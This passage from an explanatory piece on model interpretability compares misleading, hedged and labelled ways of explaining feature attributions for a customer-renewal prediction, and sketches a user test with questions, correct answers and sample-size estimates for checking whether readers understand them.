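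**Misleading.** "Heavy use drives this customer's loyalty (+22). Advertising (+5) and reporting bugs (+3) also increase the chance of renewal, while sales calls hardly matter (+1). The discount is putting the customer off. Removing it would add 8 points."

An explanation hedged with a general warning might read, "The model predicts a 74% chance of renewal. The most important factors were monthly usage (+22), the discount (−8), ad spend (+5), reported bugs (+3) and sales calls (+1). Please note that correlation does not imply causation."

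A feature-by-feature explanation could carry this label: "The model predicts a 74% chance of renewal, compared with 60% for the average customer. The points below show how each feature changed the prediction, not what would happen if the company changed that feature."

| Feature | Points | Why it predicts renewal | Evidence of an effect on renewal | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly usage | +22 | Probable cause, but customers who need the product also use it more | Staff judgment; nobody has measured need | Do not expect 22 points from encouraging use |
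| Discount | −8 | Customers with large discounts renew less often, and sales staff offer them to the least interested | None that separates discounts from lack of interest | Keep discounts until a randomised trial |
| Ad spend | +5 | Follows usage and recent upgrades | An adjusted comparison found none, but was too imprecise to rule one out | Do not spend more because of this number |
| Reported bugs | +3 | Customers who need the product are more likely to report bugs | None; staff see no way for a report itself to help | Do not ask for reports to raise renewals |
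| Sales calls | +1 | Probable cause, partly through interactions, which have their own points | A comparison that let interactions vary found a benefit | Consider testing more calls |

The misleading version turns statements about the prediction into statements about the customer. Its last sentence is wrong even about the model, because the −8 is an average over many comparisons and entering a discount of zero could change the prediction by a different amount. Sarpong and Commey found a similar mistake in published papers, which claimed that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's attribution.

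The hedged version contains no false statement, but it leaves the manager to work out which features the warning applies to. In Tešić and Hahn's experiment, a more specific warning reduced but did not eliminate people's willingness to act on the factors. The hedged version could also discourage the manager from trying more sales calls, which would help.

No experiment has compared these three versions, so the case for the labelled one is indirect. The labelled version gives a specific limit and then answers the question behind it, as the chatbot of Xuan and colleagues does. It also gives the reason for a surprising sign, as Qu and colleagues do. The results of Zheng and colleagues are a reason for caution, because a sales manager knows the subject well and might make worse decisions with all this causal information. Someone who asks only about discounts should therefore get only the row about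 discounts, with the rest available on request.

If an analyst wrongly guesses that a feature is a cause and labels it as one, readers will probably trust the label more than a bare number. The evidence for each label therefore needs its own column, so that readers don't mistake "staff judgment" for an experiment.

### A short user test

The analyst can test whether readers understand the labelled version by asking them separately whether a feature predicts renewal, whether the model uses it and whether to change it. Each question should have the answer options "yes", "no" and "cannot tell from this explanation".

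| Topic | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What predicts | Do customers with large discounts renew less often than others? | Yes |
| What the model uses | Did this customer's discount lower the model's prediction? | Yes |
| What the model uses | If someone entered a discount of zero, would the prediction be 82%? | Cannot tell |
| What to change | Would a smaller discount make this customer more likely to renew? | Cannot tell |
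| What to change | Is there evidence here that asking for bug reports would raise renewals? | No |
| What to change | Is it worth testing whether more sales calls raise renewals? | Yes |

The correct answers vary so that nobody can do well by doubting everything. Asking the questions about what to change before people see the explanation also helps the analyst distinguish beliefs it created from those they already had. The participants should include people who know the business, and a few of them should explain their answers aloud, because a right answer can come from wrong reasoning.

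To compare versions of the explanation, the analyst should assign people to them at random and include a group that sees only the prediction. The best question for this comparison is the one about a smaller discount, because the evidence supports the same answer whichever version a person reads. If the share of correct answers rises from 30% to 60%, testing about 42 people per version gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a rise from 50% to 65%, the same chance requires about 170 people per version.

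Readers who answer the questions about the model correctly and would still cut the discount have understood the chart but drawn the wrong conclusion about what to do. More detail about SHAP is unlikely to help them. The analyst should rewrite the row about discounts and test it on new readers.
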